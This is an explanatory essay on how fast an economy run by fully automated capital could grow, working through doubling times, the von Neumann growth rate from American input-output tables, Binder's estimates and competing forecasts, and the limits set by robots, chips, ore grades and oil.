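# How fast an economy of automated capital could grow, and what it would take to fund a basic income

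## Growth rates, doubling times and why labour sets the pace today

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. Since 1900 the world economy has grown by about 3% a year. Labour is a large part of what limits growth to that rate, because machines need people to run them and people cannot be manufactured. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, output would no longer depend on the number of workers, and the economy could grow as fast as its machines could copy themselves. Published estimates range from a barely visible change in growth to a world economy that doubles every few weeks. The actual rate would help determine whether such an economy could soon afford a basic income, a regular cash payment to every person without a means test or a work requirement.

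### Output and capital

Output is what an economy produces in a given period, usually a year. The common measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP counts only final goods and services to avoid double counting. The price of a car already covers the steel in it, so statisticians leave out the steel mill's sale to the carmaker. Gross world product is the sum of every country's GDP. Tom Davidson, who studied long-run growth for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2021, describes it both as the value of everything produced and as the number of people multiplied by their average income. The two are equal because whatever a buyer spends becomes somebody's income.

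GDP is a sum of money, whereas many of the estimates in dispute concern physical output, the quantity of goods. The two could part company if machines made nearly everything and the prices of manufactured goods collapsed. For that reason Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, forecasts physical output alone and makes no attempt to turn it into GDP. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Damon Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy.)

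Capital is the stock of things people have made for use in production, such as machines, vehicles, computers, power lines and buildings. It loses value each year as it wears out and goes out of date, which economists call depreciation. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures 2–4%, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the opening post of a 2026 series by Binder. An economy therefore has to invest part of its output just to maintain its capital stock.

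### From growth rates to doubling times

Growth compounds because each year's increase adds to the base for the next year's growth. If output grows at a continuous rate g per year, then after t years it is e^(gt) times its starting size, where e is about 2.718. The doubling time is 0.693/g years, since the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693.

News reports normally give the growth over a whole year instead. The difference is too small to matter at 3%, but it is large at high rates. An economy that doubles every year grows by 100% over the year, but its continuous rate is only 69%.

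| Growth over one year | Output after one year | Continuous rate g (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 times | 0.030 | about 23 years |
| 10% | 1.10 times | 0.095 | about 7 years |
| 30% | 1.30 times | 0.26 | about 2.6 years |
| 100% | 2 times | 0.69 | 1 year |
| 300% | 4 times | 1.39 | 6 months |
| 409,500% | 4,096 times | 8.3 | 1 month |

The last row shows twelve consecutive doublings. Fifty-two weekly doublings would multiply output by about 4.5 quadrillion, so output could double every week only for a short time.

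Most of this literature uses Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, which is world output growing by 30% a year, ten times the modern rate. He illustrates this with electrification, which took from about 1880 to 1950 in Britain and the United States. At ten times the speed, the change from steam and water power to electric factories and wired homes would take seven years.

### Why more machines are not enough

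When the number of workers is limited, each addition to capital eventually raises output by less than the one before, a pattern economists call diminishing returns to capital. A billion excellent laptops would raise output if they went to the workers who would gain most from a new one, and a second billion would still help somewhat. Davidson argues that after ten billion, the next billion would make almost no difference, because a laptop needs a person to use it and the supply of people is limited. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the consequences of advanced AI, makes the same point about industry in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He argues that with fewer workers per factory and per tool, each additional factory or tool is worth less.

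A textbook rule puts numbers on it. Write Y for output, K for capital, L for the number of workers and A for the level of technology, and let

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3).

The exponents roughly match the way rich countries divide their income. About two-thirds of it goes directly to wages, as the economist Robin Hanson notes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). Under this rule, doubling both machines and workers doubles output, while doubling the machines alone raises it by 26%. Doubling output with the same workforce takes eight times as many machines.

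Computing power is a real example of one input growing much faster than the others. Shulman estimates that the computer industry's revenue has historically doubled about once for every five doublings of the world's computing power. Arithmetic became almost free, but the tasks that needed people did not speed up as much.

So rich countries have little reason to invest as much as they can in new factories. They consume about four-fifths of what they produce, by Binder's account, and most of their investment replaces worn-out capital. Lasting growth has to come from more workers or better technology, and neither responds quickly to spending. The world's population grows by about 1% a year.

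Full automation would remove the limit. It means that machines can do every task that production needs, at no higher cost than a person. The cost matters because a robot that did a job for ten times the wage would not replace the worker. Such an economy runs on automated capital, meaning machines, robots, computers and buildings that produce goods, including more of themselves, without human labour. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, observe that labour is probably the only key input that nobody can readily scale up along with the economy. Once machines supply the labour, L in the rule above, factories can make more of it, so doubling the capital also doubles labour and output.

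Economists call the resulting model the AK model because output becomes a constant, A, multiplied by capital, K. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, a critique, traces the projections of both Davidson and Epoch AI's Erdil and Besiroglu largely to this model. It is fair to question the model, because it holds only while nothing else runs short, and land, ores and energy do not multiply when factories do. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and urban land about 100-fold. A 1,000-fold increase is about ten doublings, which would take more than two centuries at 3% growth a year but only a decade at one doubling a year.

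### The one-sector growth formula

With diminishing returns out of the way, the growth rate follows from some bookkeeping. Each year an economy invests a share s of its output, which adds sY to its capital. Depreciation at a rate δ takes away δK. The net change in capital is therefore sY − δK, and dividing by K gives the rate at which capital grows:

g = s(Y/K) − δ.

If output stays proportional to capital, this is also the growth rate of output. Technology affects the growth rate through Y/K, the annual output per unit of capital. Economists usually quote the inverse, the capital-output ratio K/Y.

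With a capital-output ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5% a year, an economy that invests 20% of its output grows at 0.20/3 − 0.05, or 1.7% a year. Replacing worn-out capital takes 15 of those 20 percentage points. American investment is about this size. *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, the next post in Binder's series, puts private investment at about 18% of GDP and the part that goes into physical capital at about 13%. If the same economy invested all its output, with no change in its machines, it would grow at 1/3 − 0.05, or about 28% a year, and double in roughly two and a half years.

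That second result depends entirely on automation. Under the textbook rule, with a fixed workforce and fixed technology, output per machine falls as machines are added, and growth stops when depreciation equals investment. An economy that invested 20% of its output would end up about 15% larger than it began. One that invested all of its output, leaving nothing for people to consume, would level off at about 2.6 times its starting output.

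No economy that people live in will invest all its output. Net output is what remains after covering depreciation, and the reinvestment share is the fraction of net output that goes into additional capital. The growth rate is the maximum rate multiplied by that share. In the example, reinvesting half of net output makes the economy grow about 14% a year and double in five years.

The formula is very sensitive to what counts as capital. A capital-to-GDP ratio of 3 is typical when capital includes all of a country's buildings, even homes. Binder counts about $34 trillion of private and public capital behind American production. GDP was about $19.5 trillion in 2017, the year of his production data, so the ratio is roughly 1.7. With full investment, the same calculation then gives a doubling time of about 1.3 years. Neither figure includes the robots and computers needed to replace workers, which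 are also capital and would slow growth somewhat.

The formula also gives the capital-output ratio needed for a given doubling time. If all output is invested and depreciation is 5% a year, doubling every year requires a ratio of about 1.35. Doubling every month requires 0.12, which means that the whole stock of mines, power stations, factories and machines must produce output equal to its own value in about six weeks. Doubling every week requires it to do so in ten days.

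The reasoning above treats all capital as interchangeable, as if a lorry could be used as a lathe. If we instead track what each industry needs from every other, we can calculate the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest steady rate an economy can reach with given production methods if it reinvests all its net output.

### The range of claims

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over the coming decade. Two of these forecasts, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek, differ by a factor of about 250 on an annual basis, because Acemoglu's 0.71% is a total for ten years and Korinek's 18% is a yearly rate. The article understates this gap as 25-fold.

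Most economists' forecasts are at the low end. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu expects AI to perform only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years and to raise American GDP by about 1% over that time. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists forecasts of 0.7 to 1.3 extra percentage points of growth a year from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and 0.4 to 1.3 from the OECD for the countries most exposed to AI.

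Models in which machines take over most or all tasks give far higher growth rates. Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of about 18% a year if full automation arrives within twenty years. Epoch AI's simulation model reaches 30%, though Erdil, its lead author, has said that he does not personally predict such growth for the United States over the next ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson, writing in 2021, put them at 10% or more.

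Binder holds that physical output could double roughly every year, or every 20 months if the economy reinvested half its output. Shulman expects a doubling time well under a year, and his interviewer sums up the benchmarks he offers as pointing to a doubling every couple of months. Hanson went furthest, and did so in 2008. Extrapolating from the jumps in growth that came with farming and with industry, he wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the world economy might come to double in somewhere between a week and a month. His own inputs do not quite deliver that: a 60- to 250-fold acceleration of a 15-year doubling time gives three months to three weeks. More recently Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill have discussed "the case for weekly doubling times" on a podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

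These people are mostly answering different questions. Acemoglu forecasts the next ten years, in which he thinks automation will stay narrow. Binder assumes full automation and asks what the machines could do without further improvement in technology, while Shulman lets the technology improve as well. Binder concludes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, but this cannot fully explain their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey in which economists were asked to assume very rapid progress by 2030, with robots able to perform every task in autonomous factories. Their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was still only 3.5% a year.

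The high estimates are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Holden Karnofsky prompted Davidson's 2021 study and later, at the same organisation, initiated the project that became Binder's series. Davidson also commented on Binder's drafts. Binder's calculation does start from government statistics that anyone can check, though.

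## How fast capital can reproduce itself

Binder's calculation applies a model of an expanding economy that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1937. The model needs data on what each industry buys from every other, which come from tables of the kind the economist Wassily Leontief was compiling for American industries in the same years. Together, the model and the tables give a maximum growth rate for an economy whose machines do all the work.

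### Von Neumann's expanding economy

The model is a list of production processes. Each process turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others over a set period. For example, coal, ore and a blast furnace go in, and steel and a year-older blast furnace come out. Doubling the inputs always doubles the outputs, which economists call constant returns to scale. Workers enter the model only through the food, clothing and shelter they need, which von Neumann treated as inputs like coal. He assumed that the economy could employ any number of workers on those terms, and that it reinvested everything beyond their needs.

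That described the 1930s poorly, but it describes full automation much better, since factories can then make the workers too.

Von Neumann proved that such an economy has a maximum rate of steady growth, at which the output of every good rises in the same proportion. He also proved that a set of prices exists at which no process earns a return above that rate. These prices give the simplest proof that no other production plan can grow faster.

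### The balance equation

An input-output table has a row and a column for every industry. The column for carmaking lists what carmakers spent in a year on steel, glass, electricity and everything else they bought from other firms. Dividing each entry by the value of the cars made that year gives how many cents of each input were used per dollar of car.

To find the maximum growth rate, we need three tables of this kind, which mathematicians call matrices:

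- A holds the intermediate inputs, meaning the goods an industry uses up to make one unit of its product. (It has nothing to do with the A that stood for technology in the growth formulas above.)
- B holds the capital requirements, meaning the stock of each good an industry must own to produce one unit a year.
- D holds depreciation, meaning the amount of each good an industry needs to replace worn-out capital, per unit of output.

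Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output, and let the whole economy grow at a rate g. An industry that grows at rate g has to enlarge its capital at rate g too, so new capital takes up gBx. If nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Everything the economy makes goes into other products, replaces worn-out equipment, or becomes new equipment. The unknowns are the growth rate g and the proportions of x.

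Moving the first two terms across gives (I − A − D)x = gBx, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x as it is. The left side is now net output. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of (I − A − D) and dividing by g gives

Mx = (1/g)x, where M = (I − A − D)⁻¹B.

Each column of M lists the total amount every industry must produce to equip one industry with one more unit of yearly capacity. That total includes the steel in the new machines, the machines that wore out making the steel, and so on back along the supply chain.

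A solution to the equation is a mix of outputs that M rescales without changing its proportions. Such a mix is an eigenvector of M, and the scaling factor, here 1/g, is its eigenvalue. With 398 industries, M can have 398 eigenvalues. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the largest has a mix in which no industry's output is negative, and if every industry depends on every other, directly or through suppliers, it is the only eigenvalue that does. The smaller eigenvalues would imply faster growth, but only with negative output from some industry. The fastest possible growth rate, called the von Neumann growth rate, is therefore the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalue itself is a length of time, roughly how long the economy takes to produce as much new capital as it already has.

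### An economy with two goods

Take an economy that makes only steel and machines.

| | One unit of steel | One machine |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Machines used up | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Machines held as capital, per unit made each year | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the economy makes 3 units of steel and 8 machines a year. Steelmaking uses 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 units of steel and machine-making uses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, for a total of 3, which is all the steel produced. The two industries also use up 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 machines a year, which leaves 6.9 to add to the capital stock. That stock is 3 × 1.0 + 8 × 0.5 = 7 machines, so it grows at g = 6.9/7, or 0.986 a year, and the economy doubles in 8.4 months.

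If 10% of the machines wear out each year, replacing them takes 0.7 of the 6.9 machines and leaves 6.2. So g falls to 6.2/7, or 0.886, and the doubling time rises to 9.4 months. The proportions stay at 3 to 8 because the steel balance has not changed.

Other proportions would slow growth. If the economy made equal amounts of steel and machines, half its steel would have no use, and a unit of steel needs twice as much capital to make as a machine does. For each unit of steel and each machine it made, the economy would have 1.5 machines in use and 0.8 left over, so without depreciation it would grow at 0.53 a year and take almost 16 months to double. If it made more than 8 machines for every 3 units of steel, it would run out of steel.

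To show that no other mix can grow faster, suppose that a unit of steel sells for 1.357 machines. With no depreciation, a steelmaker that owns one machine spends 0.371 machines' worth a year on inputs and makes a profit of 0.986. A machine-maker that owns half a machine spends 0.507 and makes 0.493, which is also a return of 98.6%. Any combination of the two industries therefore yields a surplus worth 98.6% of its capital each year, so none can increase all its capital faster than that. The economy with equal outputs earns the same return, but part of that return is steel it cannot use.

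### American industry as a self-reproducing system

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* fills in the three tables for the United States. The recipes cover 398 industries and come from the 2017 tables of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the national accounts. The BEA also publishes the value of each industry's private equipment and structures, divided into about 60 types of asset. Binder traces each type to the industry that makes it, so a bakery's lorry counts as something the bakery needs from lorry factories. He also adds $4.9 trillion of roads, $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems and $0.7 trillion of public electric utilities, and assigns them to the industries that use them.

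The figure of 398 industries somewhat overstates the detail. The BEA reports capital for only about 70 broad industries, so the calculation gives each of the 398 the capital intensity of its broad industry. The capital data are therefore much coarser than the recipes, even though capital requirements affect the growth rate more than anything else in the calculation.

Binder's simplest case assumes that labour costs nothing. An input-output table does not list wages among an industry's purchases from other industries, so the only change needed is to set household consumption to zero. Whatever workers and owners would have bought then becomes new capital.

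The result depends on how many hours a week the machines run, since a lathe that works two shifts produces about twice as much as one that works a single shift. Binder allows for this by dividing the capital and depreciation tables by the gain in output. He leaves the recipes alone, because a tonne of steel takes as much ore at night as it does by day. These are his figures as revised on 9 May 2026:

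| Plant use | What it assumes | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Plants run as they do now | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Full production | No idle machines during existing shifts | 0.77 | 11 months |
| Emergency | Round-the-clock shifts, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 10 months |
| 168 hours a week | No stops of any kind | 1.38 | 6 months |

He expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. Robots could change tools and repair machines faster than human crews, but cutting tools would still wear out and furnaces would still need to cool.

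The lowest figure is the best supported, because it requires no guess about how much plants could produce. The higher ones use a Census Bureau survey in which manufacturers report how much they could produce under normal conditions and in a national emergency. The survey does not cover mining and construction, so Binder uses statistics on working hours for them, such as 46 hours a week in mining. But 46 hours is how long a miner works, and many mines run day and night with several crews. If the model uses that figure for how long the equipment runs, it overstates mining's idle capacity.

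The treatment of wear matters less. Binder assumes that a machine loses value with age, regardless of how heavily it is used. He estimates that if wear instead rose in proportion to output, the emergency rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower and the 168-hour rate about 9 points lower.

Including the cost of robots and data centres lowers the rate at current plant use from 0.61 to 0.56. Declining ore quality and construction delays lower it further.

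### What the fastest-growing economy makes

The eigenvector gives the mix of industries that grows fastest, and that mix looks very different from the one in today's American economy. Binder reports the industry shares for the version of the model that includes robots and data centres.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share in the fastest mix | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4 times |
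| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16 times |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 times |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6 times |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 6 times |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3 times |

Together these six industries grow from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. Robot manufacturing takes up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. An economy built to reproduce itself as fast as possible would consist mostly of building sites, steelworks and machine factories.

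Growth is faster with this mix than the 28% a year that the one-sector formula gave for a capital-output ratio of 3, because that ratio includes houses, shops and offices, which tie up a lot of capital and contribute very little to making machines. If the two-good economy also had houses worth as much as its seven machines, and the machine industry had to build more of them as the economy grew, the same surplus of 6.9 machines would have to enlarge a stock worth 14 machines, and growth would fall by half. In the fastest mix, each industry expands only as far as other industries need its product, which leaves out most of these buildings.

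Most of the gain comes from counting less capital. With only the capital behind American production, the one-sector formula already gave a doubling time of about 1.3 years, or growth of 0.54 a year. Choosing the best mix of industries raises that to 0.61. The long calculation and the short one nearly agree, which counts in Binder's favour because an error somewhere in the 398 columns could not then have changed the answer much. But both use the same estimate of capital, so an error in that estimate would affect both.

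### Testing the assumptions

Using dollar figures does little to distort the estimate of how fast factories can reproduce. If the price of steel doubled, every other industry would spend twice as much on steel per dollar of its own product, while steelmakers would spend half as much on other inputs per dollar of steel. These changes cancel out in the eigenvalue, provided every buyer pays the same price. Prices do affect the industry shares, which Binder warns against taking too literally.

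The valuation of old equipment is a more serious problem. The BEA records machines at their depreciated value, so the accounts list a half-depreciated lathe as half a lathe. If it still cuts as much metal as a new one, today's output uses more physical capital than the accounts show. A new factory would have to buy its lathes at full price, so the true growth rate would be lower than 0.61. How much lower depends on how quickly machines lose productivity as they age, which is hard to measure.

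Fixed recipes, by contrast, tend to make the estimate too low. Firms chose their 2017 methods to make money at ordinary interest rates. A factory that lasts fifty years makes sense at a 5% return, but at 60% it would make more sense to build a cheaper one that wears out in ten. Von Neumann's original model lets the economy choose among several processes for the same good, while Binder's tables offer only one, and adding an option can never lower the maximum growth rate. The age of the data probably matters little for cement and steel, and more for electronics.

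Assuming constant returns to scale is reasonable for factories, since a second identical factory should produce as much as the first. For mines, the assumption holds only while ore of the same quality lasts. Assuming a closed economy is more accurate for the world than for the United States, which imports many of its machines and electronics. The calculation treats those imports as if American industry made them by American methods, but the foreign factories that make them may need more or less capital.

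Binder tests whether his result depends on American data by repeating the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The international tables are for 2018 and are coarser, with only 45 industries. He excludes Ireland, with a growth rate of 1.14 a year, because multinational companies book profits there from production elsewhere, and Britain, at 0.92, because its capital data look faulty. The other 16 countries average 0.54, which means capital doubles in 1.3 years. Germany is the slowest at 0.39, Japan is at 0.50, and France is the fastest at 0.68. The United States is at 0.54 on these tables, about 11% below its result with 398 industries, because broad categories average fast-reproducing industries together with slow ones.

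The spread between countries indicates how precise these figures are. France and Germany make steel and machinery in similar ways, and Germany has the stronger machine-building industry, yet France appears to reproduce its capital almost twice as fast. The gap seems more likely to come from how statistical offices estimate capital than from differences between factories. If so, the figure for any single country, including the United States, could plausibly be off by 30% in either direction. Even the German figure implies a doubling time of 1.8 years, which is much faster than the threshold for explosive growth. China, the world's largest manufacturer, is not an OECD member and does not appear in the comparison.

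### Other estimates of growth under full automation

Binder writes that a doubling time of about a year is in line with earlier work that assumes full automation. He cites Hanson; Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek; Epoch AI; and Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. The first three sources support his number less than he suggests, mainly because none of them measures how fast capital reproduces itself.

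Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), took a standard growth model and let computers do any job that people do. Output grew by 4.3% a year before machines could replace workers and by 45% afterwards, which means a doubling every 18 months. The calculation fits on one line:

g = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.45.

The 0.01 is general technological progress of 1% a year. The 0.27 is the share of output due to computers once they have taken over human labour, and 0.5 is the share due to all other capital. The 0.347 is the rate at which computer prices fall if they halve every two years.

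Nearly all of this growth comes from the falling price of computers. If computer prices stopped falling, the same formula would give 0.01/0.23, or 4.3% a year, the same as before automation. The shares of capital and computers add up to 0.77, so doubling the number of machines raises output by only about 70%, and accumulation alone cannot sustain growth. Hanson intended this as a cautious assumption. When he raised the shares by a fifth, the doubling time fell to less than six months. When he reserved jobs worth 5% of output for people, it rose to 27 months. He also ignored depreciation and assumed that new capital starts work at once. His 45% annual growth rate is close to Binder's 61%, but Binder's economy, unlike Hanson's, does not need improving technology to grow that fast.

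Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, state the principle behind Binder's calculation. Their fully automated economy follows the AK model. In a 2025 revision, they describe its output per unit of capital as the number of machines a machine can build in a year. They conclude that growth would be rapid unless this number is very low or people save almost nothing, but they do not estimate it. Binder's input-output tables are best understood as a way of measuring it. The only growth rate for an automated economy that the 2023 version reports is Hanson's 45%, so it should not count as a separate estimate.

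Their review also describes the condition for robots to start building robots. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray call it the von Neumann singularity condition, after von Neumann's later work on self-replicating machines. It requires that, when capital is plentiful, one unit of robot labour put into making robots yields more than one unit of robot labour. Below that threshold, human workers limit growth however many machines there are. Above it, growth continues at a steady rate proportional to saving. Binder's model assumes that robots have passed this threshold.

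The 2025 revision adds a case with a fixed supply of land and other natural resources, which receive 5% of income. Automation then raises capital's share of income from 33% to 95%, and the steady growth rate equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. If technology keeps improving by 1% a year, automation raises growth from about 1.5% to 20%, and output doubles in three and a half years. Without technological progress, growth would eventually stop in this case but continue indefinitely in Binder's model.

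*GATE* (2025), by Epoch AI, simulates the path to full automation year by year. Spending on chips and research makes AI more capable, AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. As AI learns to do every task, labour becomes something the economy can accumulate, and growth approaches that of the AK model. The model assumes a planner who chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

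Unlike Binder's calculation, the model assumes that expanding capital quickly costs more per unit than expanding it slowly. The extra cost per unit is a × i/2, where i is the year's investment as a fraction of existing capital. The constant a is a length of time, roughly the period over which the capital stock could double without serious extra cost. If a were one year, an economy whose annual investment equaled 60% of its capital stock would pay 30% more for its machines. Such an increase is plausible when every firm orders machine tools at once, and it would make growth of 60% a year harder to reach than the input-output tables imply.

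According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the *GATE* model still predicts growth of 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and explosive growth around full automation. It does so even with added allowances for cautious investors, companies that cannot capture all the benefits of their research, and workers who struggle to change jobs.

*GATE* leaves out all technological progress except in AI, which makes growth in the model too slow. It also assumes, as Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges, that AI can replace human labour in every task without needing a body. This makes growth too fast, because the model leaves out the need to build robots. The second assumption directly affects how fast capital can reproduce itself, since a factory without workers needs robots as well as software.

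## What slows self-reproduction: robots, chips, raw materials and waiting time

The growth rate of 0.85 a year for round-the-clock production is calculated by assuming that labour is free, that ore and oil never become harder to extract, and that a factory starts work on the day its materials arrive. Correcting these assumptions lowers the rate to about 0.59, and some less favourable but reasonable assumptions would lower it further.

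### The cost of replacing a worker

In an automated economy, robots do the physical work, and computers control the robots and do the office work. Both are capital, so the economy has to build them before they can do any work. Their effect on growth depends on their payback time, which is how long each must run to produce what it took to make it.

A humanoid robot body could pay for itself in about six weeks. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that the body costs $30,000 and works around the clock. At $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year.

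The $30,000 figure is a forecast. Humanoids have mostly cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because firms build them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering. The case for a lower price is that their parts resemble those of a car. Binder also points to the G1, a child-sized humanoid that the Chinese company Unitree sells for about $13,500, and to Tesla's reported target of $20,000 for a full-size one.

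The payback time depends as much on the robot's assumed working hours and speed as on its price. A robot that was half as fast as a person and spent a third of its time charging or under repair would need 18 weeks to pay for itself. But a humanoid is often an expensive way to automate a job. A self-driving lorry, for example, doesn't need a humanoid to drive it. Robot factories can probably multiply fast enough too. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the output of established types of robot doubles every 10 to 16 months.

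The computing estimate starts from the human brain. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged that a quadrillion calculations a second would plausibly be enough to match it. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 quadrillion and costs $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking. Since people work only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, one server running constantly could replace about 130 of them. That comes to $3,300 of equipment per worker, which at a labour cost of $70,000 a year pays for itself in 2.4 weeks. (Binder's main text gives "about a week", but the figures in his appendix imply the longer time.)

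Adding the costs of robots and computing to the input-output tables lowers the growth rate from 0.85 to 0.79 a year. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker took ten times as much computing, the rate would be 0.46 and the economy would take 18 months to double instead of ten and a half. In Binder's table, these tenfold increases cut growth by two-fifths, although he has since written that they would not affect it significantly.

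A tenfold increase in cost is also a mild test for computing, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000 and its upper end is about 100 times his central figure. The eigenvalue, which is the inverse of the growth rate, is 1.18 years with free labour. Robots and computing add about a month at central costs and a year at ten times those costs. If that pattern held, a hundredfold increase would add about ten years, and the economy would grow by less than 10% a year.

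It is hard to imagine a mass-produced robot costing $3 million, but easier to imagine computing costing 100 times the central estimate. Each worker's share of the servers would then cost about $330,000, or $66,000 a year over a five-year life, which is about as much as the worker costs. Such an economy would only just count as fully automated, and it would grow far more slowly than Binder's. Binder answers that the cost of any given AI ability falls quickly, so an AI that only matched human wages on arrival would cost a fraction as much within a year. That is a reasonable extrapolation from recent years, but it adds technological progress to a calculation that is supposed to exclude it.

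### The dispute over chips

A common objection to yearly doubling is that advanced chip production cannot grow that fast at any price. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuits, and each costs about $300 million.

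An engineer at a Samsung chip factory describes the delays in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. A leading-edge factory takes two to four years to build. Its engineers then need another year or two to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. They run silicon wafers through thousands of steps, look for defects, adjust the settings and try again. AI could speed up the analysis, but a single run can still take months. Robots would help little, because people in these factories already do very little besides maintaining and repairing the equipment.

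The industry association SEMI projects that leading-edge chipmaking capacity will grow by 14% a year. The engineer thinks AGI and capable robots would raise that only to 17–18% over two or three years, but admits this is a guess. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also estimates that expanding data centres and chip factories takes several years. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, chip production probably has the longest delay of any route by which AI could speed up its own progress.

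ASML is expanding faster than the engineer's forecast might suggest, though well short of doubling every year. It can make about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026 (ASML, 2026). It plans to add 30% for 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110. At that pace, output would double every 2.6 years. Shipments in 2026 are on course to rise by more than 45%, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the company's July call with investors. The engineer wrote that growth from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years would be a reason to reconsider.

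Demand is growing faster still. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that the planned supply of machines will not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*, chipmakers are already trying to place orders for 2029 and 2030, and ASML will raise its prices from 2027. Memory chips are scarce and expensive too. So far, AI spending has raised chip prices more than chip production. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* attributes most of the chip market's growth to higher prices and puts growth in constant dollars at only 11%.

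Binder replies that robots and chips make up only a small fraction of a fully automated economy's output. He also argues that an industry with long lead times can compensate by building more factories at once, though he has not studied chipmaking in detail.

His first point is weaker than it looks because the capital accounts behind his tables group chipmaking with other computer and electronics manufacturing. The model therefore gives a chip factory the same capital per dollar of output as a computer assembly plant, which is almost certainly too little. His second point is right for an economy that has been growing steadily for years, but it does not help much with the first few doublings, when the extra factories would not yet exist.

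How much a chip shortage would slow growth depends mainly on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. At the central estimate, doing the work of about 160 million Americans would take 1.2 million servers containing ten million chips, and the industry already makes AI chips by the million. If replacing each worker took 100 times as much computing, the same work would require a billion chips, and chip factories would probably limit growth for many years.

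### Poorer ores and scarcer oil

Companies tend to mine the richest deposits first, so ore quality declines as they extract more. If ore contains half as much copper, a mine must dig, crush and mill twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, which takes about twice as much equipment. The cost of smelting each tonne stays the same, because mills turn both rich and poor ore into a concentrate of standard strength.

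Copper is the most worrying of the common metals. The average grade of the ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Almost all the copper that people have ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the stock of machines and buildings would mean mining roughly that amount again. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how far the grade would fall:

| Size of the economy | Copper in the poorest ore mined | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
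|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.37% | 1.4 times today's |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

In rock that contains less than about 0.1% copper, the copper no longer forms separate grains of ore. Its atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting copper from ore grains. An economy that doubled every year would be ten times its present size, and close to this barrier, in less than four years.

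Metal shortages would hardly slow growth at first, because mining is only about 1% of output. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.788 to 0.780. Iron, the main metal in machinery, is plentiful, and so is aluminium, which can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

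Oil and gas matter much more, because extracting them takes far more capital than any other kind of mining. If extracting them took five times as much capital as it does now, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58.

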